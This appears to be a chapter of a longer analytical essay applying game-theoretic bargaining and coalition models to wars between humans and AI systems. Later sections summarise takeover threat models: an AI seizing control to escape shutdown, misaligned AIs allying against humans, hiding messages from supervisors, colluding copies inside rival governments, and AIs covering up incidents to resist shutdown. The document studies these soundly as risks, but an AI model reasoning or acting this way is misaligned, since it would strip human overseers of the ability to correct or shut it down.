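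Two sides can be slightly overconfident and still reach a deal. Here, their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.4, which is 0.4 too much. Because the war would cost a quarter of the prize, they could still have found a deal if the excess had been below 0.25. If the costs stay the same, higher stakes leave less room for error. With a prize of 1,000, any excess above 0.025 would rule out a deal.

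Fearon argues that clashing beliefs don't fully explain why agents fight. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he holds that fully rational agents with the same information would make the same estimate. If their estimates differ, either someone is reasoning badly or one side knows something the other doesn't. In the second case, the better-informed side could share what it knows, but it often has more to gain by lying.

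To see how this leads to war, suppose A is either strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. A knows which, but B thinks the two are equally likely. Fighting is worth 70 to a strong A and 30 to a weak one, and A accepts any offer at least that good. B has two sensible options:

- Offer A 70. A always accepts, and B keeps 30.
- Offer A 30. A weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights, which leaves B with an average of 20 − 15 = 5. The average of 70 and 5 is 37.5.

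B does better on average with the low offer, even though it carries a 50% chance of war. A strong A would like to announce its strength, but a weak A would make the same announcement, so B has no reason to believe it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, accepts that such trade-offs between risk and return cause some wars but thinks they explain others badly. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength fairly well. Yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war after becoming fairly confident that he wanted more than it would ever concede. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute turned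 violent is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### When power is about to shift

Powell therefore studies cases in which both sides know everything relevant but still fight, because they can't rely on today's promises being kept later. Suppose 10 is at stake now and 100 later. A would win a war now with probability 0.6, but its chance will rise to 0.95 by the time the later prize is at stake. The winner of a war now would get both prizes, and the costs of war are the same as before.

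If B fights now, it has a 0.4 chance of winning 110, which is worth 44. Subtracting the 15 it loses by fighting, it expects 29. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole 10 now. Later, A could expect 95 − 10 = 85 from fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves B at most 15. Peace is worth at most 25 to B, so B attacks while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

A war now leaves both sides worse off than a lasting deal would. If A could commit to leaving B 25 of the later prize, B would end up with 35 instead of 29, and A with 75 instead of the 56 it expects from a war now. But once A had grown strong, it could get 85 by fighting, 10 more than by keeping its promise. This is a commitment problem, because B can see in advance that A would have a reason to break the promise.

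A smaller shift would have allowed peace. If A's chance rose only to 0.9, B could get up to 20 later and 30 altogether, which is better than 29. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, A's value from fighting rises by 29, from 56 now to 85 later, while peace saves only 25.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to governments. Rivals of the United States might attack to stop it from acquiring AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. The United States could promise restraint, but the promise would have to bind a future government with far more power than the present one, and the gains from breaking it might far outweigh any damage to the country's reputation. Rivals who trust the current leaders may also worry about the next ones, or about what the current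 ones will want once they can dominate everyone else.

Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, or expect it to be temporary. B's uncertainty about A's strength made war more likely, but uncertainty about whether this advantage is possible may give a rival a reason to wait.

### Indivisible prizes and first strikes

Some prizes seem impossible to split. Fearon mentions the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War, over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates could have taken turns, but no country would have accepted this. Mafia bosses, by contrast, apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

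Powell shows that a lottery with the same odds as a costly war always gives both sides a higher expected payoff. If A and B drew lots for the prize of 100, with a 0.6 chance for A, they would expect 60 and 40 instead of the 50 and 25 they would expect from war. But the loser of the draw would have nothing, and could still expect 50 from fighting if it were A, or 25 if it were B. Either might therefore break the deal, so Powell treats indivisible prizes as another commitment problem.

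An advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.8 if A strikes first and 0.4 if B does. A can expect 70 from a surprise attack, and B can expect 45. These are the same incompatible demands as when their beliefs clashed, but now both sides' beliefs are correct. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to a war without a surprise attack, but each would do even better by agreeing to the split and then attacking first.

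Powell also describes states going to war to escape the cost of an armed peace. If A and B together spent 5 a year guarding against each other, they would spend 30 over six years of peace, more than the 25 that the war would cost.

### Whether differing values or failed institutions are to blame

We can use these examples to test, at least on paper, Barnett's claim that wars come mostly from failed institutions and not from misalignment. A and B are equally selfish in every example, but whether they settle or fight depends on what they believe, how fast power shifts and who can strike first. This supports Barnett's view that misalignment is not enough to cause a war.

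The other half of his claim needs more care. The first example had no court or police either, and A and B still had good reason to settle. Fearon similarly objects to explaining wars by anarchy, because the lack of an enforcer doesn't by itself show what prevents a deal. But an enforcer can remove particular obstacles to a deal. In the shifting-power example, B needs at least 19 of the later prize to keep the peace. That leaves A with at most 81, when it could get 85 by fighting, so a certain penalty of more than 4 for attacking would make A's promise believable. A court would help less when A is strong but cannot prove it, unless the court could also force both sides to produce evidence.

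Closer values also make peace easier. Suppose each side in the first example values a point for the other at 0.2 of a point for itself. War is now worth 50 + 0.2 × 25 = 55 to A and 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 35 to B. If A's share of a peaceful split is x, the split is worth x + 0.2(100 − x) to A and (100 − x) + 0.2x to B. A prefers peace when x is above 43.75, and B prefers it when x is below 81.25. The range of splits that both prefer to war widens from 25 points to 37.5, though A and B already had room for a deal without this mutual concern.

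In the harder examples, the same modest concern makes a bigger difference.

| Example | Neither cares about the other | Each gives the other a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First example | Range of 25 points | Range of 37.5 points |
| Clashing beliefs | Demands 15 points too far apart | Demands 2.5 points too far apart |
| Shifting power | B attacks (29 from war, at most 25 from peace) | B can do better in peace (40.2 from war, up to 47 from peace) |

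A weight of 0.25 would have closed the remaining gap in the second row. Spite has the opposite effect. If each side counted a point for the other as a loss of 0.2 points to itself, the range in the first example would shrink to about 17 points. The range would disappear if each side minded the other's gains as much as it valued its own, because they would then have nothing to gain jointly.

As with the apple raids, either an enforcer or somewhat closer values could have prevented the war over shifting power. Whether Barnett's "mostly" is right depends on how many real disputes are so close to the line between fighting and settling that a little mutual concern would decide the outcome, and worked examples can't show how many there are.

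### Why people and AI systems might fail to settle

The philosopher Goldstein applied the bargaining model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, partly inspired by an online discussion between Barnett and Wei Dai, another commenter on AI risk. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because the model is of little use when one side loses almost nothing by fighting.

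Goldstein expects people and AI systems to be bad at judging who would win a war between them. Researchers test AI systems on sets of questions, but nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory. Neither side has an earlier war of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons may not affect a machine, and a system that behaved predictably in testing may act in unexpected ways in a new situation.

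Goldstein admits that both sides might find a war equally hard to predict, in which case they could still agree on the odds. But he thinks AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from people, and that both sides would have reasons to bluff. He also worries that many people will refuse to believe a machine could be a serious adversary. If people were certain of winning and the AI systems gave themselves an even chance, the two estimates would add up to 1.5, so war would have to destroy at least half the prize to leave any room for a deal.

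Shifting power is perhaps the greater worry. AI systems tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may increasingly improve themselves. People who expect to be much weaker in a few years have the same reason to attack now that B had. Goldstein points out that agreements on some of the issues likely to be negotiated would also shift power. Allowing AI systems to improve themselves a little would make them a little stronger, while an off-switch would make them much weaker, and either concession would change what the other side could demand next.

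Goldstein also discusses how wars stay limited. Two enemies who both want to avoid total war need an obvious place to stop, which game theorists call a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a shoreline, which both sides can recognise as a limit more easily than a line inland. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, but a side that holds back alone gets 0, so holding back makes sense only if a side expects its enemy to do the same. Enemies can often limit a war by agreeing to spare each other's cities, but AI systems may not have any cities. This problem affects how bad a war becomes more than whether it starts.

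Goldstein proposes several remedies:

- People should measure AI capabilities more carefully and design AI systems to analyse information in similar ways to humans.
- They should cap increases in AI capabilities, to limit shifts in power.
- They could give AI systems features that people also have, such as physical territory, so that both sides have similar things to protect.
- They could let AI systems take part in democratic politics, as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own.

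The model supports the cap most clearly. Holding A's later chance to 0.9 instead of 0.95 would have prevented the war in the example. But somebody has to enforce the cap, and both the AI systems and competing developers may have reasons to break it. Measurement helps only if both sides believe the results. Giving the AI systems territory or a state might give the two sides more in common, but it would also make the AI systems more powerful and better organised, which could cause the shift in power that people fear.

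When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on a forum, one reader objected that it treated humans and AI systems as two unified parties. Goldstein replied that his argument only requires one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader thought negotiating with a dangerous AI might be like negotiating with a hurricane. The comparison seems wrong for an AI that plans, since such an AI should accept an offer that serves its goals better than fighting would. The harder case is an AI so powerful that people have nothing to offer it.

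### How fear of attack can produce attack

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes an AI that earns 1 point at every step for as long as it keeps running. At each step, people shut it down with probability p. The AI can instead seize control, at a one-time cost of C, and then run forever in safety. It values a point one step from now at γ (gamma) times a point today, so a far-sighted AI has a γ close to 1. Remaining under human control is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) to it, while seizing control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The AI gains by seizing control whenever C is below

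C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step. A short-sighted AI with γ = 0.5 would not seize control even if doing so carried no penalty and the risk of shutdown were 50 per cent.

Saklakov holds p fixed but notes that an AI expecting an imminent attack in effect faces a higher p. Varying p in the formula while keeping γ at 0.99 shows roughly how much this matters.

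| Chance of shutdown at each step | Highest cost at which seizing control pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 1% | 48.8 |
| 5% | 82.2 |
| 10% | 89.8 |

Suppose the AI would lose 60 units of value in seizing control. It stays under human control when the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent, but attacks if people become nervous and raise the risk to 5 per cent. People who understand this have a reason to shut it down immediately, and an AI that understands their reasoning has a reason to attack first.

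Saklakov also models this as a game in which people choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by attacking people who trust it, trust cannot be part of an equilibrium. If it would lose, mutual trust is an equilibrium, but mutual attack may be one too, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting. Saklakov claims that conflict is also inevitable when the AI is exactly indifferent, but peace is still a fragile equilibrium in that case, since the AI gains nothing by attacking.

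If people cannot tell that an AI has no wish to take over, they may shut it down just in case. Saklakov therefore concludes that alignment has to be evident to people as well as real.

The paper's stronger conclusion, that a capable, far-sighted and misaligned AI will choose confrontation by default, relies heavily on the assumption that seizing control always works. If a failed attempt meant shutdown, the AI with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 would need about a 51 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if trying had no other downside.

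The two sides also have no way to bargain in this model. If seizing control reduced the AI's payoff by 20, the AI would attack at a shutdown risk of 1 per cent but not at 0.25 per cent. People might therefore prevent an attack by promising to shut it down less readily. But the promise would work only if the AI believed it, so people would face a commitment problem too.

### AI systems that can inspect and bind themselves

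AI systems may be able to settle disputes in ways that people can't. They might show each other their code, which would make bluffing harder, or alter themselves so that they could not break a promise. Clifton and coauthors discuss such possibilities in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which opens a Center on Long-Term Risk series on conflict between AI systems with broadly human or greater abilities. They agree that disclosure and credible commitment could prevent some conflicts. A strong A could prove its strength and get its 70 without a war, and a rising A could bind itself to leave B enough of the later prize.

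They see two barriers. The first is that adopting tools for cooperation may be risky while several powerful AI systems are still emerging in competition with each other. For instance, an AI that opened its code to a rival might reveal how to attack it. The second is computational. Saklakov explains that checking whether an AI would gain by seizing control involves solving the AI's own planning problem. When the AI can observe only part of its surroundings, no known method solves every such problem efficiently, though real problems often have some structure that makes them easier.

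Binding commitments can also cause wars. Suppose A and B dispute the original prize of 100, and each can bind itself to a tough demand before it knows what the other has done. A's demand is 70 and B's is 45. If both stay flexible, they split the bargaining range evenly. If both bind themselves, their demands total 115, which is more than the whole prize, so they must fight.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
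|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 62.5, 37.5 | 55, 45 |
| A binds itself | 70, 30 | 50, 25 |

Once one side has committed itself, the other does best to give in. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and if both rush to do so, they end up in a war that neither wanted. They know each other's strength perfectly, but the war is unavoidable because both can be relied on to keep their word. Clifton and coauthors say that disclosure and commitment alone cannot solve miscoordination or conflict-prone preferences such as extreme spite.

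An AI could also bind itself by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an advanced AI might do this to bargain better, provided others could at least partly observe its goals. Others could trust it more if it came to value keeping promises for its own sake, and it could blackmail them more effectively if it came to value carrying out threats. The degree of misalignment between two such systems would then depend partly on how they expected to bargain.

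Making every AI loyal to its own overseers would not remove the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) describes how an intent-aligned AI could still enter a conflict its overseers would not endorse. The AI might be bad at cooperating or misunderstand what they would want in a dispute, and consulting them might not always prevent a catastrophic decision. Sometimes the overseers would approve of the conflict, as B would if its AI attacked in the shifting-power example.

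## Whether future conflicts would set AI against humans or AI against AI

Barnett expects AI systems to fight one another with people on both sides, and existing human conflicts make a united human front less likely. In a separate discussion, he said some AI systems will probably coordinate much better than people can, but he doubts that this will unite them against all humans. He isn't reassured, since a world war between AI systems with robot armies could kill a great many people on every side.

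Agents with different values can still become allies, though. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different values in 1942 and fought on the same side, because both had more to fear from Germany. AI systems with different values might also ally against people if each stood to gain and could trust the others after they had won.

### Ruthenis's case for an alliance of AI systems

In the forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that AGIs misaligned with each other would ally against humans. The post discusses a proposal to control unaligned AI systems by running several and having each supervise the others. The idea is that, since the systems have no loyalty to each other, people could arrange matters so that each does best by betraying the rest.

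His argument against this has five premises:

- Several AI systems have similar abilities, soon far beyond those of people, and none of them cares about people for their own sake.
- As a group, they would gain more by taking what people hold and dividing it than by helping people keep control.
- They can agree to do this and rely on each other to keep the agreement.
- People cannot become a party to the agreement.
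- No AI system has a reason to bring people in, because it would then have to share with one more party.

Most of the post argues that AI systems could agree with one another and that people could not join them. One way they might agree is by reasoning alike. Ruthenis thinks better reasoners become more similar, because for any goal and situation there is a best action. An AI could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. If it decided to conspire and share the gains fairly, it could expect the others to decide the same, without any messages between them. He compares this to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. A third man, whom they hardly know, tells a different story and looks like a liar, although the other two had nothing against him.

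If Ana and Bea in the apple raid example were so similar that they were certain to make the same choice, there could be no outcome in which only one of them raids. They would each end up with ten sacks if both stayed home or eight if both raided, and both would prefer ten. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives Ana a reason to stay home, since her choice doesn't cause Bea's.

The reasoning also depends on the two being in the same position. Ruthenis considers an AI that pretends to cooperate while planning a betrayal, and answers that all the AIs would think of the same plan, see that it ruins cooperation, and drop it. This is more convincing when the allies are equally strong. If one is strong enough to destroy the other, both may reason perfectly and conclude that the stronger will attack.

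AI systems might also reach agreement by building a shared successor. If they learned to specify their own values exactly, they could create a new agent that pursued a weighted sum of those values, and hand over all their resources to it. People could not take part, because they would not know how to specify their own values or check what the new agent valued. Ruthenis admits that each AI might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour, but points out that people sometimes make treaties despite similar temptations.

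An AI could explain the method to people, but he thinks it would have no reason to, and could pass off a false explanation as true. He says that if people could tell the difference, they would already have built an aligned AI themselves. That claim is too strong, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it, and people who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed one.

Ruthenis adds that AI systems could hide messages in ordinary text or code, using odd phrasing that no human supervisor would notice. But he says his case doesn't depend on any of these methods. He thinks powerful parties who dislike each other often combine against weaker ones simply because they communicate more easily among themselves.

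He gives the example of a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other more than they hate the tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other in return for protection. The nation takes the offer seriously, but its diplomats meet their rivals far more often than they meet the tribesman. They hint at the offer to win a point in another negotiation, which makes the rivals suspicious and an ambush harder to arrange. Eventually the rivals make a better counteroffer, perhaps involving a trade treaty the tribesman has never heard of, and the two nations reach an agreement at the tribe's expense.

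A critic replying to the post objected that colonial powers fought each other constantly, with different peoples allied to different powers. Ruthenis asked how often those peoples had ended up better off. The critic accepted that they generally hadn't, but said that their fates varied a good deal, and that the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, probably in part because of the allies they chose. Barnett could be right about who would fight whom and Ruthenis could still be right about the outcome, because people could fight on both sides of a war and lose most of what they had when the AI systems made peace.

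The critic also rejected the assumption that no AI cares about people at all. AI systems that are partly aligned with people would have an obvious cause to unite around, and those that aren't might form a rival alliance out of necessity, much as Germany and Japan did. People would then have powerful AI allies against the other AI systems.

### Why winning allies may turn on each other

An alliance of AI systems against people would have to hold together after it won. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) study this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In the simplest version of their model, a group with more than half of the total strength can remove everyone else. Nobody can make a binding promise, and the winners can then turn on each other.

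They give an example with three parties, whose strengths are 3, 4 and 5. Any two are stronger than the third.

| Alliance | Party it can remove | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 4 removes 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 5 removes 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 5 removes 4 |

In every alliance, the stronger ally would eliminate the weaker one next, so the weaker one refuses to join. All three parties therefore survive, although none of them likes the others and no law protects them. The group of three is self-enforcing, meaning its members have no reason to turn on each other.

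Soviet politics in the 1920s shows what can happen to an ally who misjudges this. Stalin joined Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev. By 1930 he had removed Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky from the leadership too. Over the following decade he had all of them killed except Tomsky, who shot himself before he could be arrested.

The result changes if all three parties are equally strong. If each has a strength of 4, any two can remove the third, and neither of the remaining two can then overpower the other. Two equally strong AI systems could therefore trust each other in an alliance against people even if neither could make a promise.

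A binding agreement also changes it. Suppose the winners divide everything in proportion to their strength. With all three parties present, the party with strength 3 has 25 per cent and the party with strength 4 has 33 per cent. If these two could bind themselves not to fight each other, they could remove the party with strength 5 and have 43 and 57 per cent.

Sociologists had earlier made different predictions about groups of three. Theodore Caplow argued in the 1950s that the strongest member may be at a disadvantage, because two equal but weaker members will combine against it. If the members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, his theory allows the weakest to join either of the others. It rules out an alliance of the two strongest, because the middle member can already dominate the weakest and would gain nobody new to control. William Gamson predicted the winning alliance with the least combined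 strength, which here is 3 and 4 and excludes the strongest member. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) reformulated both theories in more general mathematics.

Both theories assume that an ally cannot destroy its partner after winning, so they fit a family or a committee better than a fight for survival. They would also fit AI systems that could make binding commitments to leave each other alone. People would then be in danger if they were the strongest party, whereas in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI systems' distrust of each other would protect people.

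### Humans as the strongest, the weakest or an irrelevant party

Suppose people have a strength of 5 and two AI systems have strengths of 3 and 4. Everyone survives if nobody can make binding promises, but if the AI systems alone can make them, they remove the people.

Now suppose people have 3 and the AI systems have 4 and 5. An agreement between the two AI systems again removes the people, and gives the weaker AI 44 per cent of everything. But if people can also make binding promises, an alliance with them would give the same AI 57 per cent, because they would claim a smaller share than the stronger AI. People's weakness can therefore make them attractive allies if others can trust them, so Ruthenis's argument depends heavily on people being unable to join the agreement.

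With more AI systems, people can be in danger even if nobody can make a promise. Suppose three AI systems have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and people are a fourth party. The same rules apply, and when several self-enforcing alliances could win, the one with the least total strength forms because each member gets a larger share.

| Strength of humans | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The three AI systems |
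| 2 | Humans and the AI systems of strength 3 and 4 |
| 10 | The three AI systems |
| 13 | Humans alone |

People have a strength of 10, which is more than any two of the AI systems combined, but the three AI systems together have 12 and can remove people. The AI systems can trust each other afterwards, because a group of 3, 4 and 5 is self-enforcing. They couldn't trust people in the same way, because if any two of them helped people remove the third, people would then be strong enough to remove both helpers.

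If people have strength 2, they help keep an alliance stable. The AI systems of strength 3 and 4 cannot trust each other alone, since the stronger one would win any fight between them. If people join, the system of strength 4 no longer has more than half of the alliance's strength, and all three can safely combine against the strongest AI. If people have strength 0.5, they are too weak to restrain the system of strength 4. They are then an irrelevant party, and the AI systems divide what people had.

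This example treats people as a single party, which Barnett thinks is a mistake. If two rival governments split the strength of 10 equally, each has 5, as much as the strongest AI. The other two AI systems, with 3 and 4, then need one partner of strength 5, and two of the three candidates are governments. If they choose at random, mixed sides are twice as likely as an alliance of all three AI systems against both governments. But at least one government loses in either case, so the division makes mixed sides more likely without making people safer overall.

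The model makes the strong assumptions that the larger side always wins at no cost and that every party would remove all the others if it could. When fighting is very destructive, even a party that expects to lose may be able to bargain for something. Irrelevant people might also survive because nobody bothers to attack them, but they would still be in danger if they held land or energy that the AI systems wanted or lived where the AI systems fought.

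### When many copies count as one agent

An AI company can run thousands of copies of one model. If the copies act as one agent, a world with many AI systems might contain only a few parties. Copies that share their aims completely also have no reason to betray each other. In the example with parties of strengths 3, 4 and 5, the weakest refuses to join the party with strength 4 because it expects that party to attack it later. If these two parties were groups of copies whose only aim was to have as many paperclips as possible, no matter who made them, neither would gain by removing the other, and they could safely ally against the strongest party.

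AI systems can run the same software and still have conflicting aims. If two copies of a model work for competing firms and each wants its own firm to win, they have the same character but conflicting aims, like sisters who each want to live alone in their mother's house. Copies that each wanted to keep themselves running would also conflict whenever there wasn't enough computing power for all of them.

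A good test of whether a copy of an AI is acting as part of a larger agent is whether it would give up its resources, or let somebody delete it, to serve the group's aims. A copy that would resist is a separate agent, even if it usually cooperates with the others.

Even copies with the same aims could fail to act together. They may have different information, lose contact, or be unable to tell a real copy from an impostor. Their aims may also drift apart if their owners train them further or if they keep separate memories, and copies that began as one agent could become several factions or entirely separate agents. But identical copies given identical information may make the same choice without arranging it beforehand. This supports Ruthenis's argument about similar reasoning better than the hope that different systems will converge.

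Who fights whom in a future conflict depends partly on whether AIs are loyal to their operators. Suppose the North Korean and American governments both rely on copies of the same model. If every copy serves its operator, the copies would fight each other on behalf of their governments. If the copies all secretly pursue an aim of their own, they would be a single faction working inside both governments. That faction might let the governments exhaust each other while its copies avoided harming one another, and people might not notice until late in the war that the AIs were on neither government's side.

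Few companies train the most capable models, and they use similar methods and much of the same data. Their models might therefore have similar aims even when the companies are rivals. Similar training could equally produce models that each serve their own operators, in which case conflicts between operators would become conflicts between their AI systems. People could watch for copies of a model that favour each other and stop using them. This would be easier if the copies began to favour each other before they became good at hiding it.

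### Promises that people can and cannot make

AI systems might bind themselves by showing each other their code or altering their own aims, as the previous section described. Who sides with whom depends on whether people could join such agreements. If only AI systems can verify each other's promises, they have an advantage over people in forming alliances. If people also learn to verify an AI's aims, they could trust AI systems through the same technique that lets those systems trust each other.

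Two AI systems may not learn much about each other's aims by inspecting each other's code. A neural network's code contains mostly numbers, and nobody can yet infer the network's aims from them with confidence. Ruthenis expects much more capable AI systems to solve this problem. Until they do, the two systems would have to judge each other largely by behaviour, and each would know that the other was already deceiving people.

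People also have some advantages. They can make contracts that courts enforce, while AI systems plotting a takeover could not ask a court to divide the proceeds. Their plot also requires them to break laws and promises, which gives each less reason to trust the others. Successful revolutionaries often turn on each other for similar reasons. The AI systems might instead arrange for each to keep enough power after the takeover to defend its share, though this would be hard to do in secret.

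People's promises can be hard to trust too. A company may offer an AI money or protection and later change its mind, and a few employees can hardly guarantee it legal rights that would survive a change of government. An AI might also suspect that an offer is a test to get it to admit it is misaligned. People would probably need a government's support to make large promises believable.

### A common fear of shutdown

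AI systems with no other interest in common may all want to avoid being shut down or retrained. This would unite them if people threatened them all at once. For example, if a government announced that it would switch off every advanced AI after the next serious incident, a system that had done nothing wrong would have a reason to help the one responsible hide the evidence, or to join it in resisting the shutdown.

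Each AI aims to keep itself running, but not necessarily to keep the others running. When an operator shuts down one system, its rivals may get its computing power and customers. People can use these competing interests by punishing only the systems that take part in a plot and rewarding those that report it.

Suppose five AI systems plan to seize something worth 100. They expect to succeed with probability 0.6 and share the prize equally, and they get nothing if they fail. Each can expect 0.6 × 20 = 12, so a guaranteed reward of more than 12 would persuade any of them to report the plot. With ten systems and the same chance of success, each could expect only 6, so a reward of more than 6 would be enough. Each system is even more inclined to report the plot if it fears that another will do so first.

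The reward works only if the AI systems believe people will pay it. If they think the probability of payment is 0.5, then with five conspirators the offer would have to be more than 24. Adding conspirators may also raise the plot's chance of success. Copies that share all their aims would compare the reward with what the whole group stood to gain. Five such copies could expect 60 from the plot, so offering 12 to one of them would not work.

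How much people would have to offer AI systems for their cooperation also depends on what the systems want. An AI that would be satisfied with a modest amount of computing power might accept it in exchange for cooperating. One that wanted as much of the universe as possible would demand far more, and people might refuse or be unable to commit to providing it. However, a single AI willing to cooperate could expose a plot, and only a few people would be needed to make it a smaller offer.

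People would also have to judge whether a report was true. Paying for reports gives AI systems a reason to invent plots or accuse their competitors. If an AI had tried to copy itself onto an outside server, investigators might find clear evidence. But if two AI systems agreed about everything people could check this month and disagreed about what a policy would do in five years, people would have little basis for choosing which to believe. Track records would help, but a patient AI could build a good one by being honest until the stakes were high enough.

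Some ways of using AI would make a plot harder to organise. Another reply to Ruthenis's post points out that an AI need not run continuously or remember its work. It could receive a few necessary facts about a hospital patient, recommend treatment, and lose all memory of the case before assessing the safety of a building. It would have little opportunity to negotiate with other systems. But people would have to give up the systems that can manage long projects, which are the ones competing firms and governments have the most reason to use.

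That competition makes Barnett's prediction more likely as long as the AI systems remain loyal to their owners. A government that went to war would use its AI systems to fight, so both sides would include people and AI systems from the start. Even if the systems became disloyal, rivalry between their owners might prevent people from responding together, because each government would be reluctant to switch off its own systems while its enemy kept using theirs.

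## How anarchy among agents holds or breaks down

Agents with no enforcer above them can still settle into a lasting pattern, as the street sellers do with their corners. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) regards anarchy as a spontaneous but fragile order that lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everybody earns enough to stay alive. The examples in a book chapter of the same title (Hirshleifer, 2009) include nations struggling over resources, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners facing claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals. The seals presumably all value the same things, and they fight because they can't all have them.

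### Farming and fighting

Suppose A and B live on 100 acres. Each acre supports a fixed amount of effort, and each farmer decides how much of it goes into crops and how much into fighting for land. The land then divides according to

A's land / B's land = (A's fighting effort / B's fighting effort)^m,

where m is the decisiveness of fighting. If A fights twice as hard as B, A gets 1.4 times as much land when m is 0.5, twice as much when m is 1, and four times as much when m is 2.

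Land also provides the resources for the next round of fighting, so an early lead can grow. Suppose A starts with 60 acres and both farmers always put the same fraction of their effort into fighting. A's holding then changes as follows.

| Decisiveness | Start | After one season | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 53 | 51 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 69 | 84 | 96 |

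When m is below 1, the lead shrinks each season until the farmers are close to equal again. When m is above 1, the lead grows until one farmer has almost everything. When m is exactly 1, nothing restores equality, and a farmer who puts slightly more of his effort into fighting increases his advantage every season.

If the farmers put different fractions of their effort into fighting, f for A and g for B, the land ratio r stops changing when r = (r × f/g)^m. Solving for r gives r = (f/g)^k, where k = m/(1 − m). With m at 0.5, k is 1, so a farmer whose fraction is 10 per cent larger than his rival's ends up with 52 acres to the rival's 48. With m at 0.9, k is 9, and the same difference gives him 70 acres to 30.

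We can now work out how much two equal farmers will fight if each wants the largest harvest he can sustain. If A raises f by 1 per cent, the land ratio rises by k per cent. Since B holds half the land, A's own holding rises by about half of that, or k/2 per cent. Meanwhile, the effort A has left for each acre of crops falls by f/(1 − f) per cent. A stops adding to his forces when the gain equals the loss:

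k/2 = f/(1 − f), which gives f = m/(2 − m).

| Decisiveness | Share of effort spent on fighting | Harvest of each farmer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 1 |

If neither farmer fought, each would harvest 50, but neither can safely stop alone, because the other would take his land. Wittenberg, in *To Prey or Not to Prey?*, suggests treating models of this kind as a continuous prisoner's dilemma, since the farmers choose how much to fight. Ana and Bea could only raid or stay at home, and the "state of nature" table in *AI Rights for Human Safety* also gives each side only two options.

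A survival minimum can make anarchy fail well before m reaches the limit of 1. If each farmer needs a harvest of 15 to live, anarchy fails once m passes about 0.82. This can happen without either farmer winning, because both can starve while still holding 50 acres each.

The limit of 1 depends on land adding to fighting strength, which lets a winner use what he has taken to take more. Conquest threatens anarchy most when this is possible. If each farmer had a fixed amount of labour however much land he held, the same calculation would use m in place of k, and the share spent on fighting would be m/(2 + m). When m is 1, that share is only a third, and the farmers could go on living side by side.

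### More contestants

Adding farmers to the same 100 acres shrinks each holding and makes everyone fight more, because each farmer has more land to take from others. With two equal farmers, each can take up to 50 acres, and with ten, each can take up to 90. With N equal farmers, each spends a share m(N − 1)/(N − m) of their effort on fighting and harvests 100(1 − m)/(N − m). The following figures are for m = 0.5.

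| Farmers | Share spent on fighting | Each harvest | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33 | 67 |
| 3 | 40% | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 43% | 14 | 57 |
| 10 | 47% | 5 | 53 |

The share approaches m as the number of farmers grows, so crowding alone never pushes it above one half here. The survival minimum is a tighter limit. If everybody needs 15, this land can support three farmers but not four. If each newcomer brought 50 acres, the harvest per farmer would fall less, from 33 with two farmers to 30 with three, and never below 25.

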